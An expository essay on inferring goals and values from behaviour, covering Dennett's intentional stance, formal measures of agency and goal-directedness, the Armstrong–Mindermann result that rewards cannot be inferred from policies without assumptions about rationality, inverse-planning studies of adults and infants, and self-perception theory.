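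He takes a larger example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell turns off. In principle, these cells can form a general-purpose computer programmed to play chess against itself. The science writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would take about 10¹³ cells. An observer could predict the machine's behaviour perfectly by applying the rule to each cell. She could also make a prediction in her head by asking what a good chess player would do next, though it might be wrong because the program may play badly.

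Dennett's position lies between mentalism and the model-based account. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, a mentalist, held that if talk of beliefs and desires predicts behaviour, there must be a matching pattern in the brain, partly hidden by noise. Dennett replies that the same pattern can have a different source. In his example, he starts with blurred clusters of dots and repeatedly gives all the dots in a small, randomly placed window the colour of the majority. Sharp-edged bars appear, although nothing in the process specifies an edge. He suggests that beliefs similarly have sharp edges because people have to put a much messier process into separate words.

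Dennett still thinks mental states have effects, because for him, finding the right kind of predictive pattern is finding a causal power. For example, a sign that reads "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what people take it to mean predicts the crowd better than the colour of the lettering does. Dietrich and List could accept most of this, since they also identify mental states at the level where those states help predict and explain behaviour.

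They would probably resist Dennett's next step. Suppose Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella. Their interpretations are equally compact and equally reliable over the long run, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she kills herself, Jones can call it noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them described her real beliefs. He concedes that a close look at the moments before her death would favour Brown, but replies that anyone who looks that closely has left the intentional stance. That explains why Brown and Jones would both miss the evidence, but it doesn't show that the evidence has no bearing on what Ella wanted.

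### Agents and devices

Researchers have since turned Dennett's idea into formulas. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description. A device maps inputs directly to outputs, whereas an agent picks outputs that serve some utility function. Their observer starts with even odds between the two and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)).

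Here x is everything the system has perceived and y is everything it has done. M_g(y | x) is the probability of those actions averaged over all the agents the observer considers, and M_d(y | x) is the average over all the devices. In the most general version, a description that is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so making a description one bit shorter doubles its odds. If we again ignore the bits needed to state the rules, the odds favour the walker's goal over the plain list of moves by about 23,000 to 1, but they favour "heads north-east" over the goal by about 11 to 1 on a single walk.

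The test of the formula used a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device responded only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move, which still allows more than 10¹⁴ different devices. An agent headed for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. The table shows the negative natural logarithm of the moves' probability under each description, so a lower number means a better prediction.

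| What the system did | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Headed for magenta, then turned and went to green | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
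| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92 per cent) |

These results depend on which hypotheses the observer considers. The system that switched goals counts as an agent only if the observer allows for agents that do so. Otherwise its score is 92.1, and the observer favours the device description. The wall-follower might have looked more like an agent if the observer's list of possible goals had included avoiding walls, but the list contained only the four balloons. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective and reflects the observer's background knowledge.

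They also discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play at a high level by merely reacting to the current position, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. A goal can thus be the best description of a system that does no explicit planning.

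The comparison becomes less reliable when the observer allows every possible program. A program for a device can contain a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device never needs more than a fixed number of extra bits, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising descriptions for computing time as well as length. They then have to add a penalty for describing a system as an agent, because otherwise every system might look like one. The later papers *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) treat agency as something an observer may choose to read into a system, usually in many different ways. The 2025 paper expresses doubt that anyone could sort agents from non-agents by their behaviour, even in principle.

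### Degrees of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much a particular goal helps to predict behaviour, without first deciding whether the system is an agent. In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The proposed goal gives it a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. To find out what a mouse with this goal would do, they don't assume that it is perfectly rational. They use a whole family of planners:

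π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s]).

This is the probability of move d when the cheese is on side s, and E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of that move. The number β measures how reliably the mouse picks the better move. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows, its probability of picking the better move approaches 1. This planner is the most random of all those that achieve the same level of success, so it makes the fewest other assumptions about the mouse.

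Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the amount by which the best planner in the family predicts better than chance. With n possible moves, it is

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)],

where π is the mouse's actual behaviour and E_π is the average over what it does. For a series of decisions one adds up the terms. The planner with β = log 2 moves towards the cheese exactly 80 per cent of the time. Its average log probability is 0.8 · log 0.8 + 0.2 · log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves.

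A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that always failing is as unlikely to happen by accident as always succeeding, though they mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score. If the walker picks at random among the shortest routes, and only arrival by the twentieth move counts, he scores 22.5 bits. This is 40 minus 17.5, and it omits the 8 bits for naming the goal.

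If the observer doesn't know the goal, he takes the highest score that any utility function in some chosen class achieves. MacDermott and colleagues measured scores for both known and unknown goals in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent has to cross from one top corner to the other. A cliff runs along the top row, and wind sometimes blows the agent towards it. When they made more of the agent's moves random, both scores fell towards zero. In a second experiment, they kept the agent optimal and widened the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the known goal fell, since success at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. But the score for an unknown goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal of only those squares predicted its moves better than the true one. An observer who didn't know the designers'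 intentions would have credited the agent with a more specific goal than the designers gave it.

An observer can also mistake a means for an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through certain intermediate steps, it scores at least as high for some goal about those steps as for any goal about the outcome. If a man can warm his room only by lighting a stove, his behaviour in that room gives an observer at least as much reason to think he likes lit stoves as to think he likes being warm.

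The score also depends on the situations in which the observer watches the system. Two nearly identical systems can get very different scores if one early difference leads them to different parts of their environment. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a high score as evidence of goal-directedness, but don't treat a low score as proof that a system has no goal.

### Which goal, and at what level of detail

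Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind is objective. Their best argument is that goals described at different levels of detail can predict the same behaviour. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and in a simple maze it would make the same moves in each case. It may even be looking for something yellow without being aware that it is cheese. *The AI is the model*, a post on value learning, raises a related problem about people. A man who wants to go to the gym does not want a particular arrangement of atoms. To describe his desire, an observer needs a model that includes gyms as the man thinks of them.

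Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's other examples are less troublesome. In one, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, so moving at random is as good as any other strategy. They think that whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how one sets up the problem. But if every move leads to the same utility, π_β gives every move the same probability whatever β is, and the score is zero. That seems right, because behaviour can't show that a mouse wants something that would happen anyway.

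They have a stronger case when agents respond to one another. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They also describe a 2025 proposal by Tom Everitt and colleagues to measure what a system can do, then how fully it uses that ability for a given task. This would distinguish a mouse that doesn't want the cheese from one that can't reach it.

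Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes the fit between a system and an observer's model of it. The formula for MEG only partly supports this. Two observers who agree on the environment, the variables and the possible utility functions will calculate the same score. But observers can choose these differently, and the system's behaviour doesn't determine which ones they choose.

### A utility function for any behaviour

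If an observer may use any utility function he likes, every system has a goal. Let h be a complete history of what a system perceives and does, and define

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one the system's program produces, and 0 otherwise.

The system then maximises U, whatever it does. Alexander's robot maximises such a function when it shoots at blue things, and still does when the lens makes it shoot at yellow ones. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this result by defining utility over things other than the system's own actions. They point out that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would be uninformative, because any fixed rule for producing text would get the top score.

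Another way to avoid this problem is to count the bits needed to specify a utility function. One that picks out the walker's exact twenty moves takes 40 bits, as many as a list of the moves, and doesn't help predict his next walk. *The AI is the model* notes that a person's utility function over whole histories of the world would be too large to construct or use.

Even simple utility functions can be impossible to tell apart from behaviour. In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring the reward a system is pursuing from its policy, the rule for what it does in each state. They showed that many rewards fit the same policy. A reward of zero everywhere fits every policy, because it makes no action better than any other. A walker who prefers to be rewarded sooner will take the same routes to a goal square whether the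 reward there is large or small. He will also take those routes if he is instead rewarded for each step towards the square and penalised equally for each step away.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, report that Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh later divided this ambiguity into two parts. One is the choice of scale and zero point, which is harmless because it is as arbitrary for rewards as it is for utilities. The other disappears if the observer can watch optimal behaviour in enough different environments. For example, if there is a café on the walker's goal square, the observer could move the café and see whether he follows it. But this works only if the walker acts optimally. Otherwise, if he goes to the old square, he may have wanted the square all along, or he may have wanted the café and gone back out of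 habit.

### Three pairs that fit any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann study the case where the observer doesn't know how rational the person is. They treat the person's planner, including all biases and mistakes, as a function p that takes a reward R and returns a policy π, so that p(R) = π. They also assume that the observer knows the whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every state. Further observation would therefore add nothing, and the observer only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward.

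An observer can't infer an agent's reward from its policy alone. For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that turns the reward into the policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return that policy. The policy therefore rules out no reward. Armstrong and Mindermann add a result by Everitt and colleagues that whatever a helper in this position does, there is some reward under which the helper loses at least half of the largest loss possible under any reward.

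Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann make simplicity precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They give three absurd pairs that are nearly as simple as any pair can be. To apply these to the walker, suppose he always goes north or south before east or west, so he always makes the same move from a given square.

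In one pair, the planner is rational but short-sighted, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward is 1 for the action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other. On this reading, the walker wants to make each move he makes, so he gets what he wants at every step.

Another pair reverses both parts. The planner is anti-rational and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The reward is −1 for the prescribed action and 0 for the rest, so under this pair the walker always makes the move he likes least.

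The remaining pair combines an indifferent planner, which returns the same policy whatever the reward is, with a reward that is zero everywhere. Under this pair, the walker moves as he does without wanting anything.

All three pairs predict his walks perfectly, but how someone should help him depends on which is right. If the rational reading is right, she should leave him alone. If the anti-rational one is right, she should stop him at once, and if the indifferent one is right, nothing she could do would make him better or worse off.

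The proof that these pairs are simple is short. From any pair that fits, one can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward. From the policy, one can construct each absurd pair with a few more lines of code. For the indifferent planner p_π with zero reward, this means that

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for every pair (p, R) that fits the policy, where K is complexity and c is small in any reasonable programming language. The same holds for the other two pairs. Making the observer count computing time as well does not help.

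A short description of the walker's policy can mention the goal square without implying that he wants to reach it. A plain list of his moves on the 255 other squares takes 510 bits, while "go north or south, then east or west, until you reach this square" is probably a good deal shorter. Someone who interprets the walker as a rational, short-sighted planner can use this shorter description too, by saying that he gets a reward for each move it prescribes. The goal square is then part of the description of the policy, and reaching it is worth nothing in itself. Dennett's pattern is as real as before, but the observer can't use it to separate what the walker wants from how well he pursues it.

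The theorem establishes a near tie. It doesn't show that the pair most people would consider correct is *more* complex than the absurd ones, and for a walker this sensible it may not be. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is more complex for human beings. Their reasons are that people in different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, that people disagree about which answers to a well-known puzzle about gambles are rational, and that the same person can change his mind about it. This is good evidence that ordinary judgements of rationality contain a lot of detail that one couldn't infer from behaviour, though Armstrong and Mindermann describe most of the argument as qualitative.

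The problem also affects sensible pairs of planner and reward. If a pair fits the policy, so does the pair with both reversed, and it is about equally simple. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who calls with a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and expect to win, because few hands could beat hers. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and expect to lose because he is betting so confidently. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call.

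If Alice were a computer program, one could look for the lines that estimate her chances of winning and see whether she calls when they are high or when they are low. But this helps only if the parts of the program mean what they appear to mean. In a trained neural network, it is often unclear where to look. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its raw weights. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, but a different way of examining the networks might have succeeded.

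### Whether simplicity or rationality can rescue the inference

Watching people in more environments does not remove the absurd pairs. A policy covers every state the person could be in, including those in which the café has moved, so a pair that fits the whole policy also fits the person's behaviour in the new environments. More observations do help someone who hasn't yet learned the policy to predict what the person will do next.

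Another reply is that value learning faces no worse a problem than science in general. Infinitely many theories fit any set of observations, yet induction works because scientists give very little weight to needlessly complicated theories. If neural networks also favour simple solutions, they should learn sensible values from enough examples, even though infinitely many reward functions fit those examples. This is a good answer to the objection that too many reward functions are possible. It also gives a reason to reject utility functions that merely list what a system did.

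A preference for simplicity does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann, whose theorem already grants the observer one. When two scientific theories make the same predictions in every possible case, a scientist can usually pick either without much harm. The three pairs also do this, and are about equally simple, but a helper who picks the wrong one may work against the person she is trying to help.

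The reply is more convincing for systems that learn from examples with rewards attached, such as answers that people have rated. The ratings are evidence about the reward itself, and simplicity can help extend them to new cases. But rating is also a form of human behaviour, and treating high ratings as signs of approval depends on the assumption that people rate more or less rationally. Simplicity cannot replace that assumption, because an anti-rational rater, who gives the highest ratings to the answers he likes least, is no more complicated than an honest one.

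Researchers who infer goals from behaviour make some such assumption at the start. The most common is that people are noisily rational, meaning they usually choose the better option and make bad mistakes less often than small ones. The planners π_β in the formula for MEG have this form, and the agents in the balloon experiments are a cruder version. The assumption excludes the indifferent planner and, if β is positive, the anti-rational one. But it goes wrong when people keep making the same mistake. Someone who smokes every day while trying to stop will look like someone who wants to smoke. Owain Evans and colleagues have dealt with particular biases, such as planning only a short way ahead, by inferring the bias and the preferences together, but they had to specify in advance which biases a person might have.

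Assumptions of this kind include a view of what counts as rational behaviour, which observation cannot supply, so Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative. The theorem applies to human observers as well as machines. Yet people judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and did not come from watching one another.

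## How people infer what others want

Psychologists have tried to work out what these shared assumptions are. Their leading proposal is that people expect one another to plan. When an observer sees someone act, she looks for the wants that would have made the action worth choosing. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this idea into a model with two parts. The forward part describes how the observer thinks people act. It uses the same planners with which MacDermott and colleagues scored the mouse, so the probability P(*a* | *u*) that someone with utilities *u* picks action *a* is proportional to exp(β · EU(*a*)), where EU is expected utility and a higher β means more reliable choices. The backward part is Bayes' rule:

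P(*u* | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | *u*) · P(*u*).

Here P(*u*) is what the observer believed about the person's wants before seeing the action. After seeing it, the observer becomes more confident of the wants that made it likely and less confident of the rest.

### A walk past a food truck

*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who walks past a Korean and a Lebanese food truck to reach a Mexican one. People who see this infer that she knew the Mexican truck was there and that she likes its food best.

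A version with two trucks and made-up numbers shows how the inference works. Suppose the utility of each option is what the meal is worth to Alice minus 1 for the walk to the Korean truck or 4 for the walk to the Mexican truck. The observer starts with three equally likely possibilities: the Mexican meal is worth 4 more to Alice than the Korean one, the same, or 4 less. If it is worth 4 more, walking on to the Mexican truck is better for her by 4 − 3 = 1, since the longer walk subtracts 3 more. With β = 1, she then walks on with probability e / (e + 1), or 73 per cent.

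| Worth of the Mexican meal, compared with the Korean | Chance that Alice walks on | Observer's belief if she walks on | Observer's belief if she stops at the Korean truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 more | 73% | 94% | 12% |
| The same | 5% | 6% | 43% |
| 4 less | 0.1% | 0.1% | 45% |

Much of the observer's confidence that Alice prefers the Mexican truck comes from the extra walk. If both trucks had been equally close, the observer would have been only 65 per cent confident after seeing Alice choose the Mexican one. If Alice had stopped at the Korean truck, the observer couldn't have told whether she preferred Korean food or didn't mind, because that truck was closer. The observer can also use her new beliefs to predict a 95 per cent chance that Alice will choose the Mexican truck if the two park side by side tomorrow.

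These conclusions depend on β. An observer who considers Alice erratic (β = 0.1) is only 41 per cent confident that she prefers Mexican food. If an observer who considers her anti-rational (β = −1) saw her walk on, they would arrive at the beliefs in the last column. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot justify assumptions such as that β is positive.

### Dots in a maze

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested whether people's judgements match such calculations. They showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a maze with a wall and three marked goals. Each animation paused before the dot reached a goal, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In a second experiment, 16 participants saw a longer path and judged which goal the dot "had in mind" at an earlier point. In a third, 23 participants watched a dot take one or more routes to a goal and then predicted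 its route from a new starting place.

The researchers compared three versions of inverse planning with the simple heuristic that the dot is heading for whatever it has just moved towards. The table shows how closely each one's predictions correlated with people's answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What the observer assumes | Goal during the movement | Goal in hindsight | Route from a new start |
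|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Heuristic: the latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first two experiments the heuristic does almost as well as the best planning model, because their predictions agree on most trials. The trials on which they differ have a wall with a gap in it. Goal A was in the upper right corner and goal B in the lower right. Sometimes the dot went round the wall when it could have gone through the gap. Its latest moves then fitted A and B equally well, but people rated A nearly twice as likely, since a dot on its way to B would have taken the short cut. The heuristic does not predict this difference. It also fails in the third experiment, where people who had seen a dot make the same detour from different starting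 points expected it to make that detour again.

The results are good evidence that people take into account what someone could have done instead, but weaker evidence that they assume any particular degree of rationality. Baker and colleagues chose β separately for each experiment, and the best values for the most successful models were 2, 0.5 and 5. They also told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens, so the experiments don't show when people would treat a moving thing as an agent.

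### Costs and rewards

The food-truck calculation separates how much someone values an outcome from how hard it is to get. *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) proposes that people make this separation from early childhood. On this account, people have an intuitive theory that others choose, with some noise, the plan with the highest utility, meaning rewards minus costs. The theory implies that the more effort someone makes to get something, the more their effort reveals about how strongly they want it. A refusal reveals more when little effort is required. Someone who won't cross the room for a biscuit probably doesn't want it, but a person may like biscuits and still not cross town for one.

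In one experiment, five-year-olds saw a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally close, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. The puppet had chosen each treat once, but the children said it preferred crackers. In another experiment, one puppet liked crackers better than cookies and a second liked both equally. The cookies were on a low box and the crackers on a high one, and both puppets took the cookies. When the researchers asked which puppet couldn't climb, children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither puppet had tried to climb.

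Children also consider how much effort an action takes when they judge character. Two-year-olds watched one puppet start a musical toy at once and another succeed only after several attempts. Both puppets then refused to help a parent with the toy. The toddlers preferred to play with the competent puppet but judged the less competent one nicer, presumably because helping would have been harder for it.

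Jara-Ettinger and colleagues stress that they are describing people's theory of how others act, which may differ from how others actually act. They compare it to intuitive physics, which is too simple but good enough for catching a ball. They suspect, for example, that people read too much into a friend's failure to do a small favour. The friend may have wanted to help and planned badly, but the intuitive theory makes little allowance for bad planning. Their position is close to the model-based account of values, at least for the values people ascribe to others. However, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues also consider the theory right "at its core" about everyday choices, which a mentalist would welcome.

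They also suggest that the first economists to write down utility theory may have been formalising common sense, just as psychologists are doing now. If so, the resemblance between the two is not independent evidence that either is true. It also slightly weakens Dietrich and List's case for mentalism, since economic theories may contain preferences partly because their inventors already thought in those terms.

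### What infants expect

In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (2017), Liu, Ullman and colleagues tested whether 80 infants who could not yet talk reason the same way. In the first experiment, 24 infants watched an animated character approach two others. To reach one of them, it jumped over a low barrier but turned back from a medium one. To reach the other, it jumped over the medium barrier but turned back from a high one. Then the barriers disappeared, and the character went to one of the two from a point halfway between them. Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them. The infants in this experiment looked for an average of 28.4 seconds when the character chose the one it had made less effort to reach, and 21.8 seconds when it chose the other.

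Higher barriers also require longer and faster jumps, so infants might have been responding to distance or speed. The second experiment used ramps of different steepness, and the third, with 32 infants, used gaps of different widths. The averages were 30.9 against 27.1 seconds for the ramps and 23.1 against 17.5 for the gaps. In each experiment the character had approached both targets equally often. The differences are modest, but chance would rarely produce them in all three experiments, and no single physical feature explains them all. In *Dangerous Ground*, a later study that varied how far a character could fall, one-year-olds inferred that the character cared more about goals it took greater risks to reach.

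What infants infer is a preference for one cartoon figure over another, which is much narrower than a value.

### Where people depart from the models

An exact Bayesian observer considers every possible goal, which people can't do when there are hundreds. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes a task in which participants guess what word someone is spelling with lettered blocks. The model that best matched their guesses uses the visible letters to generate a few candidate words, then checks only those by inverse planning. It was about as accurate as exact inference with a fraction of the computation. It also reproduced a mistake that exact inference does not explain, in which misleading letters lead people to guess the wrong word. Someone who sees EAR, for instance, may settle on "bear" and be slow to think of "linear".

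People also infer things that the standard model leaves out. Suppose Alice and Bob buy several dishes and eat from the same plates. A standard model explains this by their tastes, since sharing is an efficient way to try everything. Most people would also conclude that they are a couple or close friends. To capture this, Chen and colleagues add a cost for discomfort,

discomfort = risk × (1 − I)^γ,

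where "risk" is how much an action exposes two people to each other, I is how intimate they are, from 0 to 1, and γ sets how quickly intimacy removes the discomfort. With a risk of 5 and γ = 1, sharing a fork costs two colleagues with an intimacy of 0.1 a discomfort of 4.5, and a couple at 0.9 only 0.5. Across six preregistered experiments with 1,554 participants, Chen and colleagues report that the extended model captures what people infer about desires, surroundings and relationships. So what people ascribe to others in order to explain an action is not limited to wants and beliefs. But because researchers can turn almost any consideration into another cost, such a model is informative only if they fix the costs before looking at the judgements.

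### The argument from rivalry

These studies describe the model people use but don't explain why they have it. A 2022 LessWrong post, *Why Do I Think I Have Values?*, offers a conjecture its author had thought of that day. It starts from the puzzle of Alexander's robot: if human brains execute strategies and don't maximise utility, why would they mistakenly model themselves as having values? The post suggests that people model themselves with an algorithm that evolved for modelling others as creatures with beliefs and values.

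According to the post, this algorithm was useful in the politics of early humans. Chess programs often use the minimax rule, which assumes that the opponent will always make the best available move. An early human competing for power would likewise have been safest assuming that rivals were as capable as possible. The most capable rivals make coherent decisions, which can be represented by a utility function. Incoherent rivals are not much of a threat. If a rival acts coherently only some of the time, those are the actions that matter, and one can treat the rest as noise.

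The model is also supposed to take little effort to use. An observer assumes that another person wants what a typical human wants, and notes only where he differs. She keeps track of what he can see and what he knows, and then asks what she would do in his place with those wants.

Her mistakes will also tend to be harmless. If she takes a fool for a schemer, or worries about a man who only wants to collect cool rocks, she can relax once she learns the truth. Underestimating a real enemy could do her far more harm. People also apply the same model to themselves. The author's impression is that they start by picturing themselves as perfectly rational, then adjust that picture to account for their irrational behaviour.

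### Whether caution favours assuming maximisers

The comparison with chess leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is finding out what someone wants. A chess player already knows that his opponent wants to win. In politics, assuming that a man is competent isn't enough to tell whether he wants the leadership or the rocks.

Even when trusting an enemy does more harm than suspecting a harmless person, suspicion isn't always the better choice. Suppose that trusting an enemy does 100 units of harm, and treating a harmless person as an enemy does 10, because it loses a possible ally. Suspicion then does less harm on average only if the chance that he is an enemy is above 1 in 11. At 2 per cent, suspicion does 9.8 units of harm on average and trust does only 2. Someone who puts the chance at 15 per cent can also take precautions without believing that the man is an enemy. The unequal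 harms are therefore a reason to act carefully, but they justify a distorted picture of other people only if a brain can't separate what it believes from how it acts.

A less rational rival can be more dangerous than one who pursues his goals competently. Suppose an attack would leave a rival 2 units worse off than keeping the peace. An observer who assumes he is highly rational (β = 5) puts the chance of an attack at about 1 in 22,000. If she assumes β = 0.5, she puts it at 27 per cent. An angry or drunken man may attack when a calculating one would not, so the cautious assumption here is that the rival is less rational.

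A competent rival may also hide what he wants. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* models agents that anticipate what others will infer from their choices and distort those choices, as house buyers do when they pretend not to be interested. Observers in turn learn to discount what they see. Simple inverse planning, which takes every choice as a sign of what the chooser wants, therefore works worst against the rivals for whom the algorithm supposedly evolved. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* points out that even without deception, assuming that everyone responds as well as possible to everyone else often doesn't determine what they will do. If two bands of hunters each want a valley to themselves, it makes equal sense for the first to go north and the second south, or the reverse.

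*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) uses inverse planning to infer from someone's actions whether he is helping or obstructing another person, so an observer need not assume hostility in advance. *Better Together* reports that 14-month-olds expect agents to cooperate, and experiments don't suggest that people start by assuming rivalry. Anyone who wants to help, teach or trade with another person needs to know what that person wants. Cooperation could therefore have favoured a model of other people's goals as much as competition did, and it would have rewarded accuracy more than exaggeration.

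### How cheap the model is

The post's claim that people start from a model of a typical human is better supported. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues also assume that observers begin with expectations that apply to nearly everyone, such as that sweets are rewarding and long walks are tiring. Reusing these expectations across people saves memory, just as using one planner for many walkers did on the grid.

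Baker and colleagues consider inverse planning much harder than planning, because the observer has to search through many possible combinations of wants and beliefs. Chen and colleagues note that considering every option takes so much computation that researchers have suggested people use less demanding strategies. The block-word task supports this, and the heuristic in the maze shows how well a rule that needs very little computation can do. A model of others as maximisers is short to describe but slow to run in full, so people probably keep the model and simplify the calculation.

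### Whether the model is evolved or learned

Infants use something like this model well before their first birthday, but that doesn't prove they were born with it. Liu and colleagues say their experiments don't address the question. Ten-month-olds can't jump over barriers, but they have watched other people act and felt the effort of lifting their own arms, so they could have learned the model from experience. Liu and Spelke (2017), who studied six-month-olds' expectation that agents will act efficiently, also consider the origins of the ability an open question.

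Evidence from younger infants suggests that experience plays some role. Liu (2021) proposes that three-month-olds who have not yet reached for things themselves are unsure whether a reach is an intentional action. Researchers can give them that experience early with sticky mittens, which pick up toys on contact. Liu asks whether infants could learn that reaching is intentional without practice, by seeing that it makes rewarding things happen.

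An inborn model might also contain less than the post requires. The psychologist György Gergely and his colleagues found that infants who have watched a shape hop over a barrier look longer if it keeps hopping once the barrier has gone. They explain this by assuming only that infants take account of a goal and the surroundings, and expect action to be efficient. On this view, ideas about what others believe and desire come later. It seems safe to say only that humans are prepared to see efficient, goal-directed action early in life. None of the infant studies shows that this readiness evolved for dealing with rivals.

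### Souls, egos and values

One commenter objected that the idea of "human values" dates only from the middle of the twentieth century, and that people had previously predicted one another's behaviour with other models. Christians spoke of a soul choosing between rules and desires, and Freud of an id, an ego and a superego. Asked whether he meant the idea of maximising, the commenter replied that it too had developed slowly. Around 1800, Jeremy Bentham weighed pleasures against pains but did not speak of human values, and preference utilitarianism appeared only in the 1970s.

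This objection is weak against the claim that people everywhere ascribe goals. The soul in the Christian picture has desires and makes choices, Freud's id has desires too, and five-year-olds who know nothing of utilitarianism can work out which treat a puppet prefers. The objection is much stronger against the claim that people naturally see one another as pursuing a single consistent set of values. The Christian and Freudian pictures both describe a person in conflict, without requiring one ranking that settles it. Another reader found only a "fuzzy list of wishes" in himself, with priorities that shift over time, and doubted that most people model themselves as maximisers.

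The experiments can't settle this, because they mostly involve simple goals that don't conflict with any rule. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues deliberately set aside habits and more complicated cases involving cultural norms. They could include guilt about breaking a rule among the things people weigh, so that a fasting monk weighs his hunger against the guilt he would feel if he ate. That would fit his behaviour, but his neighbours might not understand it that way. If they thought he fasted because God had commanded it, they would expect him to continue however hungry he became, whereas weighing hunger against guilt implies that he would give in at some point.

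Caution towards rivals also doesn't explain why people would misjudge themselves. Someone who overestimates how consistently he pursues his goals is no safer for it, and may take on debts he can't repay or make promises he can't keep. The last step of the argument therefore depends on the idea that reusing a model of other people may be easier than building a separate one for oneself. If people do reuse it, their mistakes about themselves should resemble their mistakes about others, even though they have evidence about themselves that observers lack, such as how hungry they feel.

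## How people infer what they themselves want

If people apply the same model to themselves as to others, much of what they believe about their own wants must come from inference. The social psychologist Daryl Bem argued for this in the late 1960s and called his account self-perception theory. He held that people learn their own attitudes partly by noticing what they do and in what circumstances, and that someone whose feelings are weak or ambiguous is in much the same position as an outside observer. A woman asked whether her husband likes brown bread may say that he must, since he is always eating it. Bem thought the husband might answer the same way.

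Bem supported the theory by reinterpreting an earlier experiment. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students either 1 dollar or 20 dollars to tell the next participant that a very dull task was enjoyable. Afterwards, the students who got 1 dollar rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got 20. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. A student who had lied for so little money could relieve the discomfort by deciding that the task hadn't been so bad. Bem explained the result without assuming any discomfort. Someone who sees a man praise a dull task for 20 dollars can attribute the praise to the money, but if the man got only 1 dollar, the observer will suspect that he means it. The man may draw the same conclusion about himself. When Bem described the experiment to other people, their guesses about the ratings showed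 the same difference. The students could therefore have reached their ratings by reasoning as an observer would, though this doesn't prove that they did.

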